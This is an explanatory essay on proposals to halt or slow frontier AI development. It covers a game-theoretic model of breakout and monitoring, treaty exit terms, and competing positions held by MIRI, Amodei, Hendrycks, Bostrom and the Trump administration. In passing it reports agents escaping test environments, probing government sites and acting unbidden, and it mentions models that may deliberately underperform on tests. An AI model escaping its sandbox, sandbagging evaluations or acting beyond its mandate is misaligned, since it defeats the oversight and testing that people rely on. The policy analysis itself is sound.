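The follower learns less from the leader as the gap narrows, until only its own research is moving it forward. If a stays constant and the gap at the start is G₀, the follower draws level after

T = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG₀/a

The lead is ordinarily measured as the time the follower would take to close the gap at its initial speed, which is G₀/(a + δG₀). Dividing T by this lead gives (1 + u)ln(1 + u)/u. If learning from the leader supplies 80 per cent of the follower's initial progress, u is 4 and the ratio is about 2, so a leader six months ahead can halt for about 12 months before the follower overtakes it. If the follower learns nothing from the leader, the ratio is 1.

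A follower that depends on the leader therefore can't catch up as fast as its recent progress suggests. However, Gan took the 12 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the doubling is not a discovery. Gan then worked backwards from that figure to calculate how much the follower must be learning from the leader, which was 81 per cent in the full model.

When both countries halt, the gap between them stays the same but the number of chips keeps growing. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so a follower that attempts a breakout, resuming forbidden development in secret, catches up faster the later it begins. It needs 12 months if it begins on the first day of the halt, 8.6 months if it begins after a year, and 5.7 months if it begins after two. The leader has that long to discover the breakout and restart its own programme.

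Gan gives each outcome a value to find out how long both countries would keep to the agreement voluntarily. A country gets 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it breaks out and the other doesn't respond in time. If the other does respond in time, both race again and each gets 1.0. If the probability of timely discovery is p, breaking out is worth 3.2 − 2.2p on average, which is no better than complying once p reaches about 0.32.

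If monitoring produces an average of m discoveries a month over a window of w months, then p = 1 − e^(−mw), and deterrence requires mw to be at least 0.383. Monitoring costs each country 27m, and neither will spend more than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing, so m can't exceed 1.5/27, or about 0.0556. The window must therefore be at least 0.383/0.0556, or about 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.9 months in month 18.9, after which adequate monitoring costs each country more than it gains from the agreement.

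| Changed assumption | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower gets 41 per cent of its initial progress from the leader | 2.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and learns nothing from it | Never holds |
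| Both countries do the same amount of safety research, and verify it | 25.5 |

Gan had no evidence to guide the values placed on survival and on control of the technology, so 18.9 months is an illustration, not a forecast. The example also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss. But in Gan's simulation, a leader that waits out a full 36-month pause while the follower cheats still reaches the final milestone first, because the follower does research slowly once it has nobody to learn from. The finding that the window shrinks is more reliable than the date, because it holds in every variation that has a window.

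Deterrence in this model is also weaker than it sounds. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that broke out would succeed 68 per cent of the time. To reduce that to 5 per cent on the first day of the halt, m would have to be about 0.25, more than four times what either country would accept. The minimum might satisfy a government that trusts its rival to calculate in the same way, but few governments would stake their survival on that trust.

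Compute grows during the halt only if somebody keeps making chips. MIRI's treaty would let the council cap annual production so that no country could build up the means for a fast breakout, and a moratorium on chipmaking would go further. If compute stopped growing and algorithms stopped improving, the window in Gan's model would stop shrinking. Negotiators planning a halt longer than a year or two should therefore probably care more about chip production than about the exact size of the training limit.

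### How an agreement could end

How much a halt reduces the risk depends heavily on what happens afterwards. In Gan's scenario, which assumes that racing is extremely dangerous, a two-year halt by both countries cuts the probability of catastrophe from 80 to 7 per cent if the danger ends when the first country reaches the final milestone. If the other country carries on to the same milestone, the halt cuts the probability only from 99 to 79 per cent.

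In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) looked for guidance in earlier treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment. None of them defines when it would have achieved its purpose and should end. Their exit terms mostly cover countries that want to leave early.

A halt could end on a fixed date, which is easy to verify and has plenty of precedent. START, the 1991 treaty on nuclear arms, ran for 15 years with an option to extend. But the date could arrive before AI has become safe, and developers would spend the last year preparing to race. The halt could instead end after a period without serious AI incidents, but anyone who wanted it to continue could stage one. A lack of incidents under strict limits is also weak evidence about what would happen once the limits were lifted.

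Governments could instead wait for a technical achievement, such as a powerful model that nobody can induce to produce harmful output. Finke describes an exercise in which testers spent 3,000 hours on one system without finding a method that worked in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people found such a method within five days. A panel of experts could weigh this kind of evidence more carefully than a fixed test would allow, but governments might not accept the panel's judgment.

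Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the halt. These would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the halt by two years or let it end. A country could withdraw earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about that long, so members could respond if an outsider began to catch up.

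MIRI's treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift it once alignment research had succeeded for years, experts agreed that the methods worked, and controls on misuse were strong. A country that wanted to withdraw would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters before it left.

Under Finke's design, a country that wants to resume development can wait five years and refuse an extension, while MIRI's lets a country that wants to continue the halt veto any relaxation, even if the danger has passed. Governments would find Finke's easier to sign, but someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone will prefer MIRI's. Finke's design also allows for members that can't disable one another's chips and would have to rely mainly on reputation to hold each other to the agreement.

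### Where diplomacy stands

When they published the treaty, Scher and colleagues wrote that the political will for it did not exist. Finke reports that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind favoured slower development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. In June, Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* called for a verifiable option to pause. In September, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reached an understanding on the dangers of AI.

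It is much easier for two leaders to agree that AI is dangerous than to let each other's inspectors live in their data centres, but a shared understanding of the dangers is a sensible first step in a staged agreement. Scher and colleagues think the steps governments could take now include setting up hotlines between American and Chinese officials, agreeing on common standards for testing whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, and exchanging the locations of large data centres. Finke would add a survey of experts in both countries on which risks they take most seriously and how to address them.

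The bargaining would then get harder. The United States would have to give up its lead in AI, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and China claims Taiwan as its territory, so even deciding who signs for the factories would be delicate. The proposed solution is for Taiwan to accept inspections without joining the agreement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

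### Old models and secret projects

While a worldwide halt holds, it stops the race towards more capable systems, including the largest and least predictable training runs. Existing models remain available, including open-weight ones such as Kimi K3, and may become more useful, since a new way of prompting can sometimes improve their results considerably. Against misuse, a halt mainly gives defenders time to prepare for a fairly stable set of models instead of new ones every few months.

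How dangerous the remaining models are depends on when the halt begins. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues didn't find it obvious that running existing models could do much to advance superintelligence, so their treaty concentrates on training. They warned that if developers built models able to automate much of AI research before the halt, inspectors would also have to monitor how models are used, which is far more intrusive. Frontier companies now rely on their models for a growing share of that research, so a treaty signed in 2027 would probably need to include this monitoring.

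Secret projects would remain possible under either version. A project could start with a stolen or published model and a few thousand unregistered chips, and other governments might suspect it existed long before they could prove it. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders could then have to choose between accepting the risk that the project succeeds and abandoning the halt to build superintelligence themselves.

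## Which level of stopping do people argue for, and why do they disagree?

Nearly everyone in this debate wants somebody to be able to stop some AI. Even President Trump said in April that there should be a kill switch. People disagree about how much a stop should cover, and most argue for one of five positions: withdraw the models that fail and keep building, slow the whole industry, halt frontier development everywhere, deter dangerous projects by threatening to wreck them, or continue development.

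### Stop the models that fail

People who favor stopping only particular models argue that some models are more dangerous than others. One may write attack code for anyone who asks, while another released around the same time refuses. If tests can identify the dangerous model, a government can block it and leave the others available for useful work. Mistakes are also easy to correct because a developer can restore a model within weeks, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

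American policy in 2026 has mostly followed this approach. The Internet Governance Project (2026), which researches internet policy, describes an executive order from early June that told agencies to set a classified threshold for "covered" frontier models. Developers could then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House called in the leading companies in August to clear up confusion about the rules but did not make them public, which annoyed smaller laboratories.

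The Internet Governance Project also gives a reason to go no further than this. It has published research disputing that self-improving software would become an autonomous, all-powerful system. Without that danger, more ordinary problems remain, such as Claude's ability to find software vulnerabilities, which the group accepts is a real risk. It doesn't campaign for governments to withdraw models, and it is uneasy even about official review before release. Its essay responds to Anthropic's June call for an option to pause and doesn't discuss the July attack on Hugging Face. That attack involved no self-improvement, but agents did serious things that nobody had asked for.

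### Slow the industry

Amodei calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and developers can build it safely. The last reason matters most. Amodei argues that developers can change the risk of disaster, which depends on how carefully they train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. If that is right, a permanent halt gives up the benefits to avoid a danger that careful work could make very small. But careful work takes time, so developers have to slow down.

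In the September essay, Amodei defines pacing as taking enough time to align and safeguard each model, with outside evaluators to confirm that this has been done, and says explicitly that it doesn't mean halting training. The November version is stronger. ABC News quotes a proposal to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

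Amodei thinks the 2023 call for a pause made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. It would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers have something to study, and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He also sees the need as more urgent now, because he fears that within 6 to 12 months of September, a swarm of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

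Sam Altman has also said OpenAI would welcome a slower pace and described AI development as "walking a narrow middle path", according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Trump insists he's not downplaying AI risk* (2026).

Mowshowitz objects that Amodei claims good practice can make the risks small but doesn't really argue for it. Anthropic hopes to lead by example, and Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz believes Anthropic's standards are far too low. If so, its rivals are copying both its haste and its inadequate precautions.

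### Halt development everywhere

MIRI reaches its position by elimination. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe four ways the world might respond to advanced AI and rate each one's risk of four kinds of catastrophe. In "Off Switch and Halt", countries build the means to stop frontier AI development and then use them. In a "US National Project", the US government races to superintelligence and tries to control AI worldwide. "Light-Touch" leaves most decisions to companies, much as happens now. Under "Threat of Sabotage", countries hold each other back by threatening to damage each other's AI projects.

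| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting harmful regime or values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

A national project would race to build systems that nobody knows how to steer, and rivals might attack it. Even an American victory wouldn't last, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the report, because the AI systems would end up with the power. Light-Touch has the same problem, and it also involves the open release of very capable models, which terrorists could use to make biological weapons. Barnett and Scher think these weapons are much easier to make than to defend against, though some people hope to counter such threats with better defences.

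The ratings are the researchers' own judgments, and the good ones in the top row seem to apply to a halt that works. Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" separately, as a drawback. A failed attempt could leave the world in one of the other rows, with less trust between governments than before. The argument also depends heavily on their view that loss of control is the default result of building superintelligence soon. Someone who put that risk at 2 per cent could read the same table and prefer Light-Touch for its quick economic benefits.

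MIRI would build the off switch first. It accepts that the United States might pause alone for a while, as leverage for a global pause, if it were confident that other countries' technology wasn't yet a threat. But MIRI thinks an international pause would probably be safer and politically easier.

### Deter dangerous projects

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that governments could hold back the most dangerous projects without a formal agreement. A country racing to build superintelligence puts every other country in danger if it loses control of the system, and may be able to dominate them all if it keeps control. Its rivals therefore have good reason to sabotage the project, and a government that knows this has less reason to start one. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in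 which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return.

The threats escalate in stages. Spies first read a developer's messages, and saboteurs may then secretly spoil training runs or make chips fail more often. The next stages are open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, then missiles, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Protecting a large data centre from all this would be very hard. Burying one could take three to five times as long as building it normally and raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars, and it would still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers.

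Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to keep sabotage from becoming war by making the steps of escalation clear in advance, building data centres far from cities, and letting rivals check that a site is only serving ordinary customers. They don't expect the standoff to last for decades.

*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid, and because each side would suspect the other of working in secret. It also rejects leaving companies alone, as well as an American project to win the race, since China could watch such a project by satellite and would respond to it.

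Barnett and Scher find it unclear how stable such a standoff would be. Security at AI projects would have to keep out terrorists but still let in rival governments. The threat works fairly well while frontier training needs many thousands of chips in places that everyone can find, but less well if that changes. Governments could also misjudge how far a rival has got, because a training run that will produce superintelligence may look much like one that won't, whereas a nuclear launch is hard to mistake. And countries that have given up on domination might still build very capable systems to make money, and lose control of them.

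### Press on

Trump's argument is mainly about China. On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay appeared, he told reporters that the United States was ahead and should stay there because "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He accepted some guardrails but thought winning would itself help with the risks, and he blamed unnamed "negative forces" for warnings about "things that won't happen". Later that month, after agreeing with Xi Jinping to share information on AI dangers, he said the country would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

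The White House accord of 29 September put this into practice. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting companies police themselves. The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards, but Trump said it was only "morally binding". Amodei signed it and called it "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

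The strongest form of the argument from rivalry is that a country that holds back lets another gain the power of AI first. Hendrycks and colleagues, who oppose a race, still think that the only country with superintelligence might overwhelm the others as the conquistadors did the Aztecs. The argument is much weaker when the danger is loss of control, because the United States would not win by being first to build a system that nobody can control.

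### What waiting costs

The other argument for continuing AI development is that more people will die if it is delayed. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases and ageing that superintelligence might cure. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is deciding whether to have a dangerous operation and could also die without it.

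Suppose that people now have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligent medicine would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises average life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 per cent. The figure depends on how much medicine would extend people's lives. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the limit would fall to about 33 per cent. The claim is only that people would live longer on average, not that a 97 per cent risk would be acceptable. By contrast, Hendrycks and colleagues write that when Manhattan Project scientists feared that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million.

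Bostrom uses more detailed models to estimate how long to wait while safety improves. They assume that each person has a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year before the launch, so 97.5 per cent of people survive a year's wait. If the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent today, waiting a year is worthwhile only if it brings the risk below about 18 per cent, since 0.975 × 0.82 is about 0.80. The assumed death rate is rather high, which makes waiting look worse. Worldwide, 170,000 people die each day, or about 0.75 per cent of the population a year, and at that rate the risk would only have to fall to about 19.4 per cent.

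The best delay in these models is usually a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. Bostrom suspects that safety research will go fastest once researchers can examine the finished system, so he often favours reaching that point quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before full use. This only partly supports a president who refuses to slow AI development at all.

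The calculation also leaves out future generations. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reply that appears to be Bostrom's says the paper takes only the standpoint of people alive now, which its author wouldn't endorse as the right one overall. Someone who gives weight to everyone who might ever live will accept a much longer delay for a small reduction in the risk of extinction. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström finds the paper's acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

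The benefits lost by stopping AI depend on the level of the halt. If one model is withdrawn, its customers lose some convenience. If development stops worldwide for decades, most people now alive could miss whatever superintelligence would have done for them, though MIRI would still allow specialised AI for biology and medicine.

### Is the danger in the model or in the race?

The incidents of 2026 support both answers. Each time, people could identify the agents responsible and stop them, and OpenAI traced some of the bad behaviour to particular features of its training. This supports dealing with one model at a time. But agents from separately trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic both broke out of test environments within a few months, which suggests a cause common to both companies, possibly haste or shared training methods.

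Stopping models one by one also requires a test to reveal the danger before the model does harm. MIRI warns that models may deliberately do badly on tests and that their abilities may exceed what the tests can measure. Hendrycks and colleagues think the problem gets worse once AI does AI research without people. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does research, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year, and developers could not safely rehearse the later stages.

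Two kinds of evidence would help settle the disagreement. One is a public record of how often tests before release miss a fault that later causes an incident. If they almost never do, stopping individual models may be enough. The other is whether AI's contribution to AI research keeps growing or levels off. ABC News reports that METR's researchers attributed much of Anthropic's recent acceleration to help from AI. This makes the fear of runaway self-improvement harder to dismiss than it was in 2023. It doesn't refute the Internet Governance Project, which doubts that self-improvement would produce an all-powerful system but doesn't dispute that it could make research faster.

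### Does a partial halt hand the lead to someone worse?

Trump and Amodei both fear that if the US stopped developing AI, China would overtake it. MIRI mostly agrees that a partial halt can't last, and concludes that the halt has to be global. The three draw different conclusions from the same competition largely because they disagree about whether anyone can control the AI that the winner builds.

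The company in the earlier example was fairly optimistic, so it needed a better than 57 per cent chance of bringing about a general slowdown to justify stopping alone. A pessimist might put the chance of a good outcome at 10 per cent if the company leads, 8 per cent if a rival does, and 50 per cent after a general slowdown. Stopping alone then gives a chance of 0.08 + 0.42q, where q is the chance that the others follow, and this beats 0.10 once q is above about 5 per cent. The threshold is low because, compared with a rival leading, the company's lead adds only 2 percentage points to the chance of a good outcome, while a general slowdown adds 42.

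Some of this can be measured. If the companies that consider themselves careful have as many serious incidents as the others for the same amount of work, it matters less which company leads. A company could also test whether its restraint spreads to rivals by offering a conditional pause, such as six weeks alone or six months if two named rivals joined. The halts of 2026 don't yet show whether restraint spreads, because the earlier ones followed incidents at the companies that halted, and Anthropic's November delay, which didn't follow one, is too recent.

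### Can anyone check?

People disagree less about the technical side of verification than it seems. MIRI would track chips and inspect data centres, and so would Hendrycks and colleagues. The Internet Governance Project thinks the real obstacle is political rather than technical. It once tried to help create a neutral international body to establish who was behind cyberattacks, but rival governments wouldn't commit to an institution that required them to share data and perhaps lose an advantage. It adds that even if inspectors reliably caught a large country cheating, other countries would have no way to make it stop.

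Hendrycks and colleagues' answer to that is sabotage, but their plan weakens their own objection to a moratorium. To deter a rival's secret project, a government must be able to find it, and if it can find the project in time to wreck it, it can also tell that the rival is breaking a treaty. MIRI's draft treaty also allows members to attack a violator's hardware as a last resort. The two plans therefore need much of the same intelligence and rely on much of the same threat. They differ on whether governments should write down the rules first and on how much AI those rules should forbid.

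A cheap trial could settle some of this. The United States and China could each let the other inspect two or three declared data centres. Each could also hide a small cluster on its own territory to test whether its own inspectors could find it. If the inspectors regularly missed clusters large enough for a forbidden training run, the sceptics would have a strong case.

### Would progress jump when a halt ended?

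Another objection to pausing is that computing power would accumulate. Factories would keep making chips while nobody was allowed to use them for frontier training, so the first run after the pause could be enormous. Researchers would have had no intermediate models to learn from, so the pause might make the most dangerous step larger.

Suppose the computing power available for one training run doubles each year, which is about as fast as investment in AI training has grown for nearly a decade, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. Suppose also that every year better algorithms triple what each chip can achieve. After a two-year halt that restricted neither chips nor research, a developer could start a run with 2² × 3², or 36, times the effective compute of the last one. After a six-week halt, the next run could have only about 23 per cent more effective compute than the last.

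The real jump would probably be smaller. Investors who expected a long halt would buy fewer chips, and training at 36 times the previous scale would take much trial and error. Safety research would also have continued for two years. Governments could spread out the remaining jump by raising the limit gradually. If they doubled the permitted size of a training run every three months, developers would need nearly 16 months to reach the full 36-fold increase, and evaluators could examine a model at each step. Governments would need discipline to keep to that schedule, because every developer would be pressing to train at the full scale immediately.

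The objection is strongest against a national halt that lasts for years. An American halt can't close chip factories in Taiwan, and the chips American developers didn't buy might well go to other buyers. A worldwide halt could also limit chip production, as MIRI's treaty allows. The problem hardly arises when only one model is withdrawn. Chip orders would give the earliest evidence, showing within months whether buyers were stockpiling.

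### Would enforcement be a danger in itself?

The Internet Governance Project argues that a global pause that worked would involve "systematic surveillance and control" of computing worldwide. Once a claim of national security is accepted, it is hard to limit it to the threat that prompted it. As a precedent, the project mentions that the US government classified encryption as a weapon in the 1970s, then tried for decades to keep strong encryption from civilians, partly to protect its own ability to spy.

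MIRI partly accepts the concern that a halt could lead to a lasting harmful regime. Barnett and Scher rate the chance of this as "Mid", no better than for Light-Touch. MIRI's *Summary* is more optimistic, saying that an off switch built through international cooperation would help prevent such a regime. A footnote adds that any safe path gives fewer parties control over AI, and that this is most dangerous when one country already has a decisive advantage. By that reasoning, an agreement reached now, while countries are roughly equal, is safer than one a dominant country imposes later.

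Supporters of a halt can also reply that the alternative concentrates power too. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that whoever wins a race to superintelligence could use it to run a surveillance state that nobody could overthrow. Such a state would probably be worse than an inspectorate for data centres, but it is only a possibility, whereas a worldwide halt would need the inspectorate from the start.

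The powers needed to enforce a halt would also have to grow, because better algorithms would let fewer and fewer chips do forbidden work. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor individual machines, or governments would have to suppress research into better algorithms. Monitoring only large data centres might be enough for a halt of a year or two, but almost certainly not for one that lasted decades.

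Lawmakers can address part of the worry by specifying in a draft law what inspectors may look at, who hears appeals and when the powers expire. The rest depends on how governments behave, and the American record so far is mixed. Officials suspended Fable 5 by private letter and later vetted models under unpublished rules, but they lifted the suspension within three weeks.

### When people only seem to disagree

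Some of these disagreements would largely disappear if people named the level they had in mind. In September, Sacks asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) presents this question as exposing the companies. Sacks is right that a company acting alone doesn't need permission, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both paused without asking anyone. But Amodei was asking for help with common limits on several companies, which competition law may forbid them to agree on themselves.

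Condon reports that OpenAI halted the training of its latest models in the same week that President Trump refused to slow AI development. These positions are consistent because OpenAI stopped part of one company's work, while Trump was talking about the whole American industry.

The same confusion affects people's reputations. Basu calls Amodei the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down and a bogeyman to Trump's movement, while Häggström counts Amodei among the accelerationists. Amodei wants to restrain every American developer, which is more than Trump wants, but he also wants to continue the development that MIRI thinks should stop.

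Two people who both say they favour "stopping dangerous AI" can want different things. Suppose a model fails a safety test, and its developer withdraws it, repairs it and releases it again, while a competitor trains something stronger. Someone who meant a model halt will think the system has worked, but to someone who meant a worldwide halt, nothing important has stopped.

People who argue for the same level of stopping can still disagree, for example about how long it should last. Bostrom and MIRI could both support a worldwide pause just before superintelligence is deployed, but Bostrom would usually end it within a few years, while MIRI might continue it for decades.
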